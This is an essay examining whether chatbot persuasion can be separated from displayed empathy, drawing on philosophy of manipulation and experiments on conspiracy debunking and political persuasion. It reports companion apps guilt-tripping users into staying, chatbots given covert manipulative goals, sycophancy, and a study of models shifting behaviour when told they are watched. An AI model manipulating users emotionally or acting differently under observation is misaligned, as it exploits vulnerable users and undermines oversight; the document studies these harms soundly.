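# Emotional manipulation by AI systems, and whether persuasion can be tested apart from empathy

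## What persuasion, manipulation and simulated empathy mean for a chatbot

Emotional manipulation by an AI system is influence that works on a user's feelings in a way that exploits or bypasses their judgement. The systems are mostly chatbots, either general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, or companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Hundreds of millions of people interact with AI-generated content every day, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts. Much of its influence on them is harmless or does them good.

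Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had a chatbot talk with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, and the conversations substantially weakened the belief. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 goodbyes to popular companion apps, with another model writing the user's lines. In 37% of cases, the app replied with an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as guilt or a hint of something left unsaid. A chatbot in either situation can sound as if it cares, but it is unclear whether sounding that way helps to influence people or only tends to accompany whatever does. The answer affects whether researchers can test a model for persuasion without also testing it for empathy.

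### Persuasion, convincing and manipulation

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, the philosopher McKenna (2025) borrows Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, in circumstances that leave the person "some measure of freedom". It is unclear whether a chatbot intends anything, so a definition that works for both people and programs leaves intention out. Persuasion then means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, by any means that leave them some freedom. This can include a lecture or a tearful plea, but not a threat at gunpoint.

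Convincing, which philosophers usually call rational persuasion, works by giving reasons the listener can examine and accept or reject. McKenna quotes a strict definition from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, under which the listener must change their mind because they recognise the speaker's reasons. If someone hears a case for higher taxes, finds it weak, and changes their mind only after reading about the subject alone, the speaker has not rationally persuaded them. Strategic persuasion is speech that a speaker chooses for its effect on the listener, whether or not it gives good reasons. The distinction between convincing and strategic persuasion owes much to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

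Manipulation is harder to define. A workable definition is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often with a concealed aim. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) count it as a harmful kind of persuasion. They build on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which uses persuasion as an umbrella term for rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. McKenna puts manipulation outside persuasion, next to coercion, because it circumvents the target's freedom. Bengio and colleagues describe it as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, and add that researchers disagree about what counts. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that neither hiddenness nor the bypassing of reason is a complete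 definition.

The distinction between persuasion and manipulation matters in practice because how much someone's opinion changes after a conversation does not show whether reasons or tricks changed it. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because the change they record may come from honest persuasion as well as from manipulation.

The presence of emotion also doesn't show whether a message is manipulative. McKenna imagines a film of life inside a factory farm, with hardly any narration. Its images are meant to shock, but they also give viewers reasons to think the farming is wrong. McKenna also imagines a historian who seems to present the plain facts but has selected them to flatter a favourite. The historian is being manipulative, even in a level tone. A test that treated emotion as a sign of manipulation and facts as a sign of honesty would get both cases wrong.

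### How a chatbot comes to sound caring

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, they feed an enormous amount of text, most of it by human writers, to a neural network, a program whose output depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. The training procedure changes those numbers until the network is good at predicting what comes next. Predicting human writing well takes some grasp of feeling. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of an angry customer, who writes a different message from a satisfied one. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's replies and the training procedure rewards the kind they prefer. So when a chatbot writes "I'm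 so sorry for your loss", it is producing the kind of sentence that countless people wrote in the training text and that raters probably liked. This doesn't settle whether training for approval also teaches a model to imitate empathy for effect.

### Three kinds of empathy

Empathy has no universally accepted definition, as Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Illusion of Empathy?*, but psychologists commonly divide it in two. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks and feels. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feelings. Some accounts, including *Tool or Companion?*, add empathic concern, the motivation to help. A person can have one of these capacities without the others, and so can recognize someone's distress accurately without being moved by it. *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population*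 lists psychopathy among the conditions in which a person may have trouble with affective empathy but not with cognitive empathy.

For chatbots, we also need the term "displayed empathy", which means words of understanding or care, whether or not a feeling lies behind them. Cuadra and colleagues chose the verb "display" over "express" because "express" implies an inner feeling.

Models score well on tests of cognitive empathy. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. A typical question describes an unpleasant supervisor leaving Alfonso's workplace and asks what Alfonso most likely feels (relief). The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. The models date from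 the winter of 2024–25, and newer ones have long overtaken them. Some of the questions may have been in their training text, since several of the tests are public. But memorization alone doesn't explain well the other half of the study, in which ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests and people found them about as hard as the originals.

Chatbots are stronger still at displaying empathy, at least in readers' judgment. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* covers eight studies that measured empathy, and in most of them the models' replies to patients matched or beat those of physicians. In the best known, from 2023, clinicians who did not know the source rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht,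 2026), participants preferred to hear from a human when given the choice, but rated the AI's replies higher when they did pick them. The chatbots that Cuadra and colleagues tested displayed empathy readily but did poorly at interpreting and exploring what the user was going through.

Agreement does not extend to affective empathy. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models scored well below people on standard psychological tests of it. But these tests were made for humans and can record only a model's answers, which may reflect how it was trained to respond. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a system that only predicts text can still produce language that reads as caring.

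Looking inside the model is of limited help. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as it processed short descriptions of emotional situations. The classifier picked the right emotion out of ten 63.6% of the time, against 10% for guessing and 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the match with the user's emotion fell from 0.239 in the user's message to 0.125 in the model's reply, and it fell most for anger and fury. Bollepally and colleagues treat affective empathy as producing an appropriate response, an unusual definition that is close to what others would call displayed empathy. This definition makes the drop hard to interpret, because an appropriate reply to a furious person is not usually furious.

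Anthropic went further with a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found patterns of activity for 171 emotion concepts. A "loving" pattern becomes active before and during the reply to a user who writes that everything is terrible. Artificially strengthening or weakening some of these patterns changes what the model does. Anthropic calls them "functional emotions" and says that none of this shows whether the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object even to that label in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and readies the body to act. They argue that Claude's patterns alter its output without any such reorganisation, and look more like learned concepts of emotions than like emotions. They do not rule out that a future model could have emotions.

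Researchers can study influence without settling whether a chatbot's empathy is real, because users see only the empathy it displays. Wenger and colleagues describe the same split over the value of simulated empathy. Some scholars call it fake and even deceptive, while others ask only whether the recipient feels comforted. The second view suits a chatbot meant to comfort people better than one meant to sell them something.

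### How well and how often

Efficacy is how much a model's speech changes people's beliefs or behaviour. Propensity is how often the model tries to persuade or manipulate, whether or not it succeeds. A chatbot that tries to make users feel guilty in every conversation but changes no one's beliefs or behaviour has high propensity and no efficacy.

Akbulut and colleagues measured both manipulative cues and their effects in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and rated it again; the difference is the belief shift. A control group read information cards instead. The researchers gave the model a covert goal in two conditions, and in one of them also told it to use manipulative techniques. They then counted the manipulative cues in its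 messages and compared the counts with the effects on participants. More cues did not consistently mean more success, so counting them in a transcript is no substitute for measuring their effect on people. Gausen (2025) explains why in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Influence depends on who the user is, how long the exchange lasts and where it takes place, so a test that examines only the model's replies misses much of what determines it.

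### One sentence, three uses

Take the sentence "I understand how hard this is for you."

A user writes that their father died last night. The chatbot replies with the sentence and asks what he was like. This is displayed empathy, but it hardly counts as persuasion, because the reply doesn't push the user towards any belief or action. It is still influence under the broad definition Gausen uses, which includes getting people to feel something they would not otherwise have felt.

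Another user believes that a government plot killed a relative. The chatbot opens with the same sentence and then goes through the evidence. If the user's belief changes, the evidence alone may be responsible, or the sentence may have made the user less defensive and more willing to consider the evidence. Costello and colleagues list feeling understood among the rival explanations they set out to test. If the evidence is sound and the user weighs it, the chatbot is convincing the user, and the opening sentence is a kind preface.

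The third user is lonely and has just typed goodnight to a companion app. The app replies, "I understand how hard this is for you, so stay a little longer." The reply gives the user no argument to examine. It pressures the user to reverse a decision they have already made, and longer sessions can earn the company money. De Freitas and colleagues give a blunter example: "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave."

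Software that scored messages for caring language would give the sentence the same score each time, even though the uses differ in what comes next and whose purpose it serves. The word "understand" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that the chatbot has worked out the user's situation, which could well be true, or it may suggest that the chatbot feels for the user, which nobody can confirm.

Several related terms describe how such a sentence can affect users. Warmth is a friendly, caring tone that leads users to infer good intent. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, including agreeing with their false beliefs. Relationship-seeking is behaviour that invites a social bond, such as self-disclosure or claims of feeling. Gausen treats relationship-seeking, persuasion and deception as separate capabilities but warns that they often work together, as when a system uses the rapport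 it has built to persuade someone more effectively.

### What it would mean to separate them

"Separable" can mean different things, and evidence for one sense need not carry over to another.

Persuasion and empathy might affect people separately, so that one works without the other. Researchers can test this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see whether the effect remains. They can remove the sympathy from a persuasive chatbot, or remove the facts and keep the sympathy, and compare how much people's beliefs change.

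Persuasion and empathy might also be separable across models, meaning that scores on the two do not rise together. A researcher can check this by testing many models on both and looking for a correlation. A correlation would be hard to interpret, though, because larger models tend to be better at most things. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training computation. If empathy scores also rise with computation, the two scores will rise together even if neither ability helps the other.

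Finally, persuasion and empathy might be separable inside a model, if someone can change one without changing the other. Researchers can try this with a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that they can strengthen or weaken while the model runs. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a study of some 3,500 people led by Hannah Kirk, used one to increase and decrease a model's relationship-seeking. Participants' wish for future AI companionship peaked at a moderate setting. To show that persuasion is separable, an experimenter would need to vary relationship-seeking in the same way and find that the model's ability to change minds on, say, tax policy stayed the same.

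These two questions can have different answers. A model's persuasive and empathetic behaviour might share so many internal mechanisms that steering can't change one without the other, even if its users respond only to the facts and ignore the tone. In that case, an ablation study that removed either the facts or the tone from the messages people read could still separate the effects of persuasion and empathy.

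One view, which Costello and colleagues support, is that relevant facts and sound arguments persuade people and a sympathetic manner adds little. Another is that displayed empathy is itself a means of influence, as when a companion app uses an emotional appeal, with no argument, to delay a user's departure. A third is that the speaker's hidden aim matters more than either facts or empathy, because both can serve someone other than the listener. This view is closest to *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots that steer the people they advise.

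## The difference between convincing someone and strategically persuading them

A speaker can state accurate facts for selfish reasons, or offer sympathy simply to help. So a speaker's words alone don't show whether their influence is honest. *The Theory of Communicative Action* (Habermas, 1984) gives the best-known account of what else matters. It distinguishes communicative action, in which people coordinate by reaching an understanding, from strategic action, in which a speaker predicts how others will respond and chooses whatever brings about the result they want.

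### Communicative and strategic action

The distinction developed from Habermas's earlier contrast between "work" and "interaction", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes. Work is choosing efficient means to an end, and interaction is behaviour that people coordinate through shared norms.

The listener's ability to say no distinguishes communicative action. Maeve Cooke, who edited and introduced Habermas's *On the Pragmatics of Communication* (1998), lists three claims that a speaker makes with every such utterance, usually leaving two of them implicit. The speaker claims that what they say or presuppose is true, that it is right for them to say it in this situation, and that they are sincere. If a dermatologist tells a patient to stop drinking, the patient can dispute the medical facts, question whether a dermatologist should be giving this advice, or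 suspect that the doctor is only working through a checklist, and the doctor then owes the patient an answer.

The sentence "I understand how hard this is for you" also makes all three claims. It presupposes that the situation is hard, which the user can judge better than anyone, and that comfort is appropriate. Mostly, though, it claims sincerity. A friend can back up that claim later by bringing dinner, but it is much less clear what would back it up when a chatbot writes the sentence.

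When a listener rejects a claim, the two sides can end the conversation, switch to strategic action or start arguing about the claim. Habermas calls the more demanding kind of argument "discourse". Cooke explains that participants in discourse have to suppose that only the better argument will exert force, that nobody has knowingly suppressed a relevant argument, and that everyone competent can join in. Real arguments rarely meet these conditions more than approximately, but the conditions serve as a standard for criticising actual conversations, including those in which one party has left out half the evidence without saying so.

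Habermas says that people who are coming to an understanding still "pursue their particular aims", so wanting something from the listener doesn't make a speaker strategic. The doctor wants the patient to stop drinking and may want it badly. The difference lies in how the doctor pursues that aim. A doctor who acts communicatively relies on reasons the patient could reject, and accepts the risk that the patient will.

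Habermas also holds that strategic uses of language are parasitic on communicative ones. A con artist's expression of concern may be an example. It works only because the victim believes it is sincere, and it would stop working if expressions of concern were never sincere.

Strategic speech need not be manipulative. Two people haggling over a used car each want the better price, and both know it. A defence lawyer chooses arguments for their effect on the jury, but some of those arguments may be excellent. A juror who examines one of these and accepts it has changed their mind for a good reason, whatever the lawyer's motive. Habermas's distinction therefore doesn't settle which strategic speech wrongs the listener, a question that philosophers who write about manipulation have tried to answer more directly.

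### Four accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons. He could now charm her, make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the benefits of what he wants, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement. Most people would call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

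One answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, in which a flashed message makes them buy a drink without thinking about it. Hardly anything works like that, and none of Irving's tactics does, since Tonya thinks about her guilt and about his sulking. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more realistic version, which defines manipulation as hidden influence. This fits misdirection well, and also framing, as when a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation mentions its 90% survival rate but not the 10% who die. It does not fit nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intention, rather than the influence, has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding that either.

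Another group of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief falls short when it is false, and an emotion when it doesn't suit the situation. Iago is a clear example, since he leaves Othello with false beliefs, baseless suspicion and a rage that nothing Desdemona did justifies. The account also covers a guilt trip that leaves someone feeling guiltier than they should. Klenk offers a counterexample in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. A politician who doesn't care about the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because those arguments win elections. The voters end up with reasonable beliefs held for good reasons, but Klenk thinks the politician has still manipulated them.

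Pressure is the natural explanation for manipulation that doesn't involve trickery. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made it clear that refusing would upset them. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. In a harsher case from Klenk, a husband tells his wife to eat the food he cooked or he will hurt himself. Pressure doesn't explain every case, though, because someone can misdirect a person without pressing them, and most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

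Pressure is also probably not always enough to make persuasion manipulative. McKenna discusses a case from George Tsai in which a father bombards his daughter with arguments for law school when she is thinking of studying philosophy. The arguments may be good, but hearing so many of them from her father puts pressure on her that reading them in a book would not. This may well be disrespectful, but calling it manipulation seems to go too far.

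Several philosophers say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, but then it is puzzling that we have one word for both. Noggle more recently proposed that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement.

Klenk thinks manipulators share a kind of carelessness. They choose a method because it works, and don't care whether it helps the other person see reasons for doing what they want. Klenk's test is whether the speaker would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed any reasons to the listener. An honest persuader would have looked for one that did, but the politician would have carried on with whatever won votes, even a catchy lie about the environment. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine may not care about the people walking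 past, but Klenk doesn't think that makes the poster manipulative.

Klenk's account may be too broad. People dress up for a job interview because it works, even though their clothes that day reveal little about what they are usually like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against the idea that all non-rational influence is manipulative, and it is also a problem for Klenk's account. Klenk can reply that manipulation is often harmless, as between lovers or when parents coax small children. The account also requires that the method really would reveal reasons. Taken literally, this condition makes an honest teacher manipulative if their explanation is so muddled that the student learns nothing from it.

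These accounts give different verdicts on the same chatbot messages:

| Message | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A companion app answers a goodbye with "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." | No, although the company's financial motive may be hidden | Yes, if the guilt is unwarranted | Yes | Yes, if the app would send whatever kept the user there |
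| A shopping assistant with a secret sponsor gives true, relevant reasons to buy the sponsor's product | Yes, the aim is hidden | No, if the reasons are as good as they look | No | Yes, if it would have used bad reasons just as readily |
| A health app reminds a user twenty times a day to go for a walk | No | No | Yes | Yes, if its designers kept the reminders only because they work |

Anyone building a benchmark that labels messages as manipulative has to choose among these definitions, and the choice can change the score. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and being hard to see through, which an influence can have to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill argues that it is better, for many purposes, to name the specific feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether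 influence of that sort is a problem. This seems right to me as a working rule for chatbots, since a researcher can check a claim like "the app makes people feel guilty for leaving".

### Emotion can carry reasons

An appeal to emotion is not manipulative in itself. Few people would call graphic pictures of what smoking does to lungs manipulative, even though smokers may learn nothing new from them. People apply the Golden Rule by imagining themselves on the receiving end of what they are about to do, and it works largely through feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if Tonya is planning something seriously wrong, Irving may not be manipulating her even if he makes her feel guilty about it.

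Noggle distinguishes emotions that suit a situation from those that don't. Fear suits a smoker's situation, for example. The guilt that a companion app provokes would suit the user's situation only if leaving hurt someone, and nobody has shown that it does. Klenk reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, in which a picture or a display of emotion counts as revealing reasons when it helps the listener recognise and respond to them.

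Tailoring a message to someone's feelings and values can also help them think more clearly. McKenna discusses Dan Kahan's suggestion that climate communicators present the problem to conservatives as an opportunity for business innovation. Someone who had dismissed the science because it seemed to belong to the other side may then consider it properly. McKenna argues that such a person changes their mind rationally, because the framing removed an obstacle to considering the evidence, and the evidence convinced them. This defence depends on the evidence being good, since the same technique would also make listeners receptive to a speaker who had none.

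### A speaker without agreed intentions

Most of these definitions assume a speaker with a mind. Habermas's sincerity claim requires a speaker who can mean what they say, and in Noggle's original account the manipulator has a view about which emotions are appropriate. For an AI system, one could instead look at the intentions of the people who built or instructed it, as experiments with covertly instructed chatbots do. But training can also give a model tendencies that nobody intended. Another option is an objective standard, like the one Jason Hanna uses for trickery, which tests whether the influence leads to a faulty belief or emotion, whatever the influencer thinks of it.

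Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, propose a third option, functional strategic action. They count behaviour as functionally strategic if the system systematically changes how it speaks to suit the social setting, independently of the content, and they explicitly do not claim that the system has intentions or experiences. They ran 100 debates on whether AI is conscious, each among four copies of GPT-5.2, and varied only a notice about who was watching. Their main measure was the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. Between the first round and the last, this ratio rose by 24.9% and 24.2% in the two conditions that described active monitoring, by 22.2% when the notice named an automated AI auditor, and by 17.7% when it described an audience of university researchers who were not monitoring the debate. Messages were longest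 for that passive audience.

The overall difference in vocabulary was statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so (p = .031), and the effect on length was much stronger. Neither effect is clearly a sign of strategy. Nobody measured whether the richer vocabulary influenced a listener or served any goal. A model trained on human writing may produce more formal text after a notice about university researchers because formal text tends to follow such notices. People also adjust their speech to an audience when they are acting communicatively, as when a teacher uses shorter words with a six-year-old in order to be understood. Adaptation to a setting therefore can't distinguish strategic action from communicative action in Habermas's sense.

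A functional definition would do better to look at whether a system adapts what it says to the effect it has. Klenk writes about people, but suggests a way to test this by asking what a speaker would have done in other circumstances, which Klenk points out causal models can represent. Researchers could give a chatbot the same persuasive task many times and vary whether sound arguments for the conclusion exist. A system that argues just as hard without them, or drops a sound argument whenever an unsound one works better, is behaving as if only the effect mattered. Researchers could establish this without deciding whether the system has a mind. However, a very simple program, such as one that tests two advertisements and keeps whichever sells more, would also count as strategic. Anyone who thinks strategy requires a strategist will find that absurd, though it may be acceptable to someone who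 wants to protect the people reading the advertisements.

### Trust phrases in machine-written arguments

Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, applied Habermas's theory to text written by language models. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The posts all date from before 2016, so no language model wrote the comments. After keeping only social and political topics, they had 13,504 posts and 7,254 comments that they counted as opinion-changing. They then gave the posts to three older models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B-instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, and told each one it had one chance to change the poster's view.

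Automatic classifiers checked each text for nine social dimensions: knowledge, power, status, trust, support, similarity, identity, fun and conflict. The study compares groups of comments using odds ratios. If something has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. Among the human comments, the odds of conveying knowledge were 1.84 times as high for those that earned a delta as for those that didn't. Dönmez and Falenska read this as "84% more likely", which is true of the odds but overstates the change in probability. If 20% of unsuccessful comments conveyed knowledge, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 1.84 gives odds of 0.46 for successful comments, which means about 32% of them conveyed knowledge.

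Similarity, meaning shared interests or outlook, was the other dimension most clearly associated with success, with 58% higher odds of changing someone's mind. Compared with successful human commenters, the models had 47% lower odds of using knowledge and 39% lower odds of using similarity. Nearly every machine-written argument expressed trust, often in an opening such as "I understand your perspective", but trust was the second-rarest dimension in the successful human comments. The models' odds of expressing support were about six and a half times those of the successful human commenters.

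In a separate exercise, crowdworkers compared arguments by GPT-3.5-turbo with 100 human comments that had each changed the original poster's view. They chose which of the two was more likely to change that view, and the majority chose the model's argument in 83 cases. This is limited evidence of persuasion because the raters were guessing what would change someone else's view, as Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge, and no original poster read the model's arguments. The result also doesn't show that the trust phrases persuaded the raters, since their preference stayed much the same whichever mix of trust and knowledge the two comments contained.

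The study describes the models as capable of communicative action, but its measurements can't establish this. A classifier can detect words that usually express trust, but not whether the writer is seeking an understanding or a result, and the instruction to change the poster's view gave the models a result to seek. Dönmez and Falenska also call it sycophantic when a model mirrors the social tone of a post, as GPT-3.5-turbo did more than successful human commenters. But the replies were counter-arguments, and matching someone's tone while disputing their opinion isn't telling them what they want to hear in the usual sense.

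### When empathy helps a listener weigh reasons

Saying "I understand your perspective" may be an honest part of convincing someone. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) argue in *Change My View* that concession and empathy can prepare a listener to weigh evidence. They start from the idea that people interpret evidence through background assumptions, including assumptions about whom to trust. Two people who reason well can see the same evidence and still disagree if those assumptions differ.

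They show this with a small probability model in which evidence E bears on a conclusion P only through a background belief M. The listener's confidence in P after seeing the evidence is

Pr(P | E) = Pr(P | M) × Pr(M | E) + Pr(P | not M) × Pr(not M | E).

Suppose a speaker says a treatment works, and a listener thinks this is 90% likely to be true if the speaker is honest and 30% likely if not. The speaker then produces references that check out, which is twice as likely if the speaker is honest. A suspicious listener who starts out 20% confident that the speaker is honest becomes 33% confident, and ends up 50% confident that the treatment works. If a sympathetic opening had first raised that 20% to 50%, the same references would leave the listener 70% confident in the treatment. A more trusting listener, who started at 80%, would end up 83% confident, so the sympathetic opening narrows the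 disagreement between the two listeners from 33 points to 13. In this model, moving one person's starting assumption towards the other's always narrows the gap. Freeborn and colleagues describe the narrowing as proportional to the change in the starting assumptions, but this is only approximately true because Bayes' rule is not linear.

In the example, the sympathetic opening raised the suspicious listener's confidence in the treatment more than the references did. The listener was 42% confident before seeing any references, and the opening alone would have raised that to 60%. The references then added only 10 points. Whether that was good depends on whether the speaker deserved the extra trust.

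Freeborn and colleagues analysed 3,051 ChangeMyView discussions. They used a language model to label the strategies in each reply, then a regression to relate those strategies to whether the poster awarded a delta, which marks a changed view. Concession had the largest positive coefficient (+0.86), followed by empathy (+0.39). Challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and deflecting (−0.48) were associated with failure. Emotional appeals, labelled separately from empathy, made no detectable difference (+0.02), so playing on someone's feelings did not have the same association with success as expressing understanding of them.

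In one thread, the poster argued that an unpleasant job with high pay is better than an enjoyable one that pays less. A reply that began by criticizing this reasoning failed to persuade the poster. A successful reply first agreed that more money helps up to a point, then argued that loving your work matters more beyond that point.

These are correlations in human conversations, and the analysis doesn't yet control for reply length or topic. People may concede more often when a discussion is already going well. The labels are also a concern. Logical reasoning and evidence had a slightly negative coefficient (−0.16), but Dönmez and Falenska found that knowledge was associated with success on the same forum, using data from the same original collection. The studies selected posts and defined their categories differently, and either difference could explain the conflict. The conflict suggests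 caution about relying on one label in one dataset.

Even if the mechanism is real, it may not apply to chatbots. In the probability model, a sympathetic opening should raise a listener's trust only if honest speakers are more likely than dishonest ones to use it. The models that Dönmez and Falenska tested expressed trust in nearly every argument, whatever the post, so these expressions were almost no evidence of anything. A user who becomes more trusting because of them is applying a rule that works fairly well with people. A specific concession, such as "you're right that money matters up to a point", is different because it commits the speaker to a premise, and the user can check whether the rest of the argument is consistent with it.

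## The view that facts do the persuading and empathy adds little

Freeborn and colleagues propose that a sympathetic opening makes people readier to weigh evidence, which implies that a chatbot should persuade less without the sympathy. The best experiments so far suggest that the loss is small. A chatbot's persuasive effect stays about the same when researchers remove most of its friendliness, but most of the effect disappears when they remove the facts from its arguments.

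Conspiracy theories are a hard test for this view. Psychologists have often explained belief in them by the needs it meets, such as a need for control or certainty. Evidence against a theory shouldn't change the mind of someone who believes it for those reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that earlier debunking had been too generic, since believers often know their theory well and each has their own evidence for it. They had GPT-4 Turbo respond to the evidence each participant had named, over three rounds that took about eight minutes. Belief fell by about 20% and had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a briefing on the study. In September 2026 the researchers released corrected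 data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but still showed a lasting fall of about 20%.

That experiment showed that the conversations changed people's minds, but not why. The AI supplied counterevidence, but it was also patient and polite, and the instructions described it to participants as neutral and non-judgmental. Any of these might have caused the change.

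### Taking out one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues investigated what the effect depends on. The 1,290 Americans in their first study each described a conspiracy theory they found compelling and explained why. GPT-4 restated the belief in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100 before and after three rounds of conversation. Their initial ratings averaged about 82.

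The baseline condition repeated the 2024 experiment. Five other conditions each changed one feature of the dialogue, and two changed how the researchers measured belief.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 10.9 |
| The AI only informed, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its replies as short as it could | 13.8 |
| Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
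| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The sentence they rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| They rated their belief before explaining it in detail | 10.3 |
| The AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. In that condition, the researchers barred the model from using counterevidence, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason, but it still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The model largely complied, making fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. Of the participants who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it, versus 16.5% in the baseline.

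Even the 3.8 points may overstate the effect of persuasion without facts. In a second study, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 1.4 points among participants who only chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. It fell by 14.6 points after the full dialogue, and by 11.8 among participants who read a single message answering the reasons they had given, with no chance to reply. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 100%, so most of the effect doesn't depend on rapport built over several turns.

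### Where the sympathy went

None of the conditions was designed to remove displayed empathy, but one nearly removed it. GPT-4o rated the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies, which the researchers grouped into five families. One family, rapport, covers validating the participant, finding shared values and attending to the feelings behind the belief. When the AI only had to inform people, its messages scored 1.42 standard deviations lower on rapport than in the baseline, a large drop, while their use of facts and evidence hardly changed. Participants' belief still fell as much as it did in the baseline.

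The model without facts, by contrast, barely persuaded participants, even though it showed as much rapport as the baseline, told more stories and made more appeals to empathy. In 91% of its first messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11.

Costello and colleagues use "appeals to empathy" to mean this second kind of message, which asks the user to feel for someone else. The rapport score is a closer measure of displayed empathy, although it also includes other qualities, such as patience.

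The researchers then compared conversations within the same condition. Messages that scored one standard deviation higher on facts and evidence were associated with an extra 4.9-point fall in belief, and those that cited more sources and experts with an extra 3.2-point fall. For rapport, the figure was −0.1 (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 1.9). These are only correlations, because the model's messages were not randomly assigned to people. Its messages may have been warmest to the people whose beliefs were hardest to change, which would hide a real benefit of warmth.

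Participants' own explanations also support this view. Those who changed their minds mostly credited facts and logic that addressed their claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. But people may not notice that a friendly tone has made them more willing to listen, so their explanations are weaker evidence than the experiment.

### Political opinions

A similar pattern appears in ordinary politics, where the facts are less one-sided than they are for conspiracy theories and both sides usually have decent arguments. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. They randomly gave each model one of eight strategies. One was to be as persuasive as possible. Others came from research on how people persuade each other,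 such as storytelling and moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values. Another was deep canvassing, a long, non-judgmental conversation in which the canvasser listens and shares experiences.

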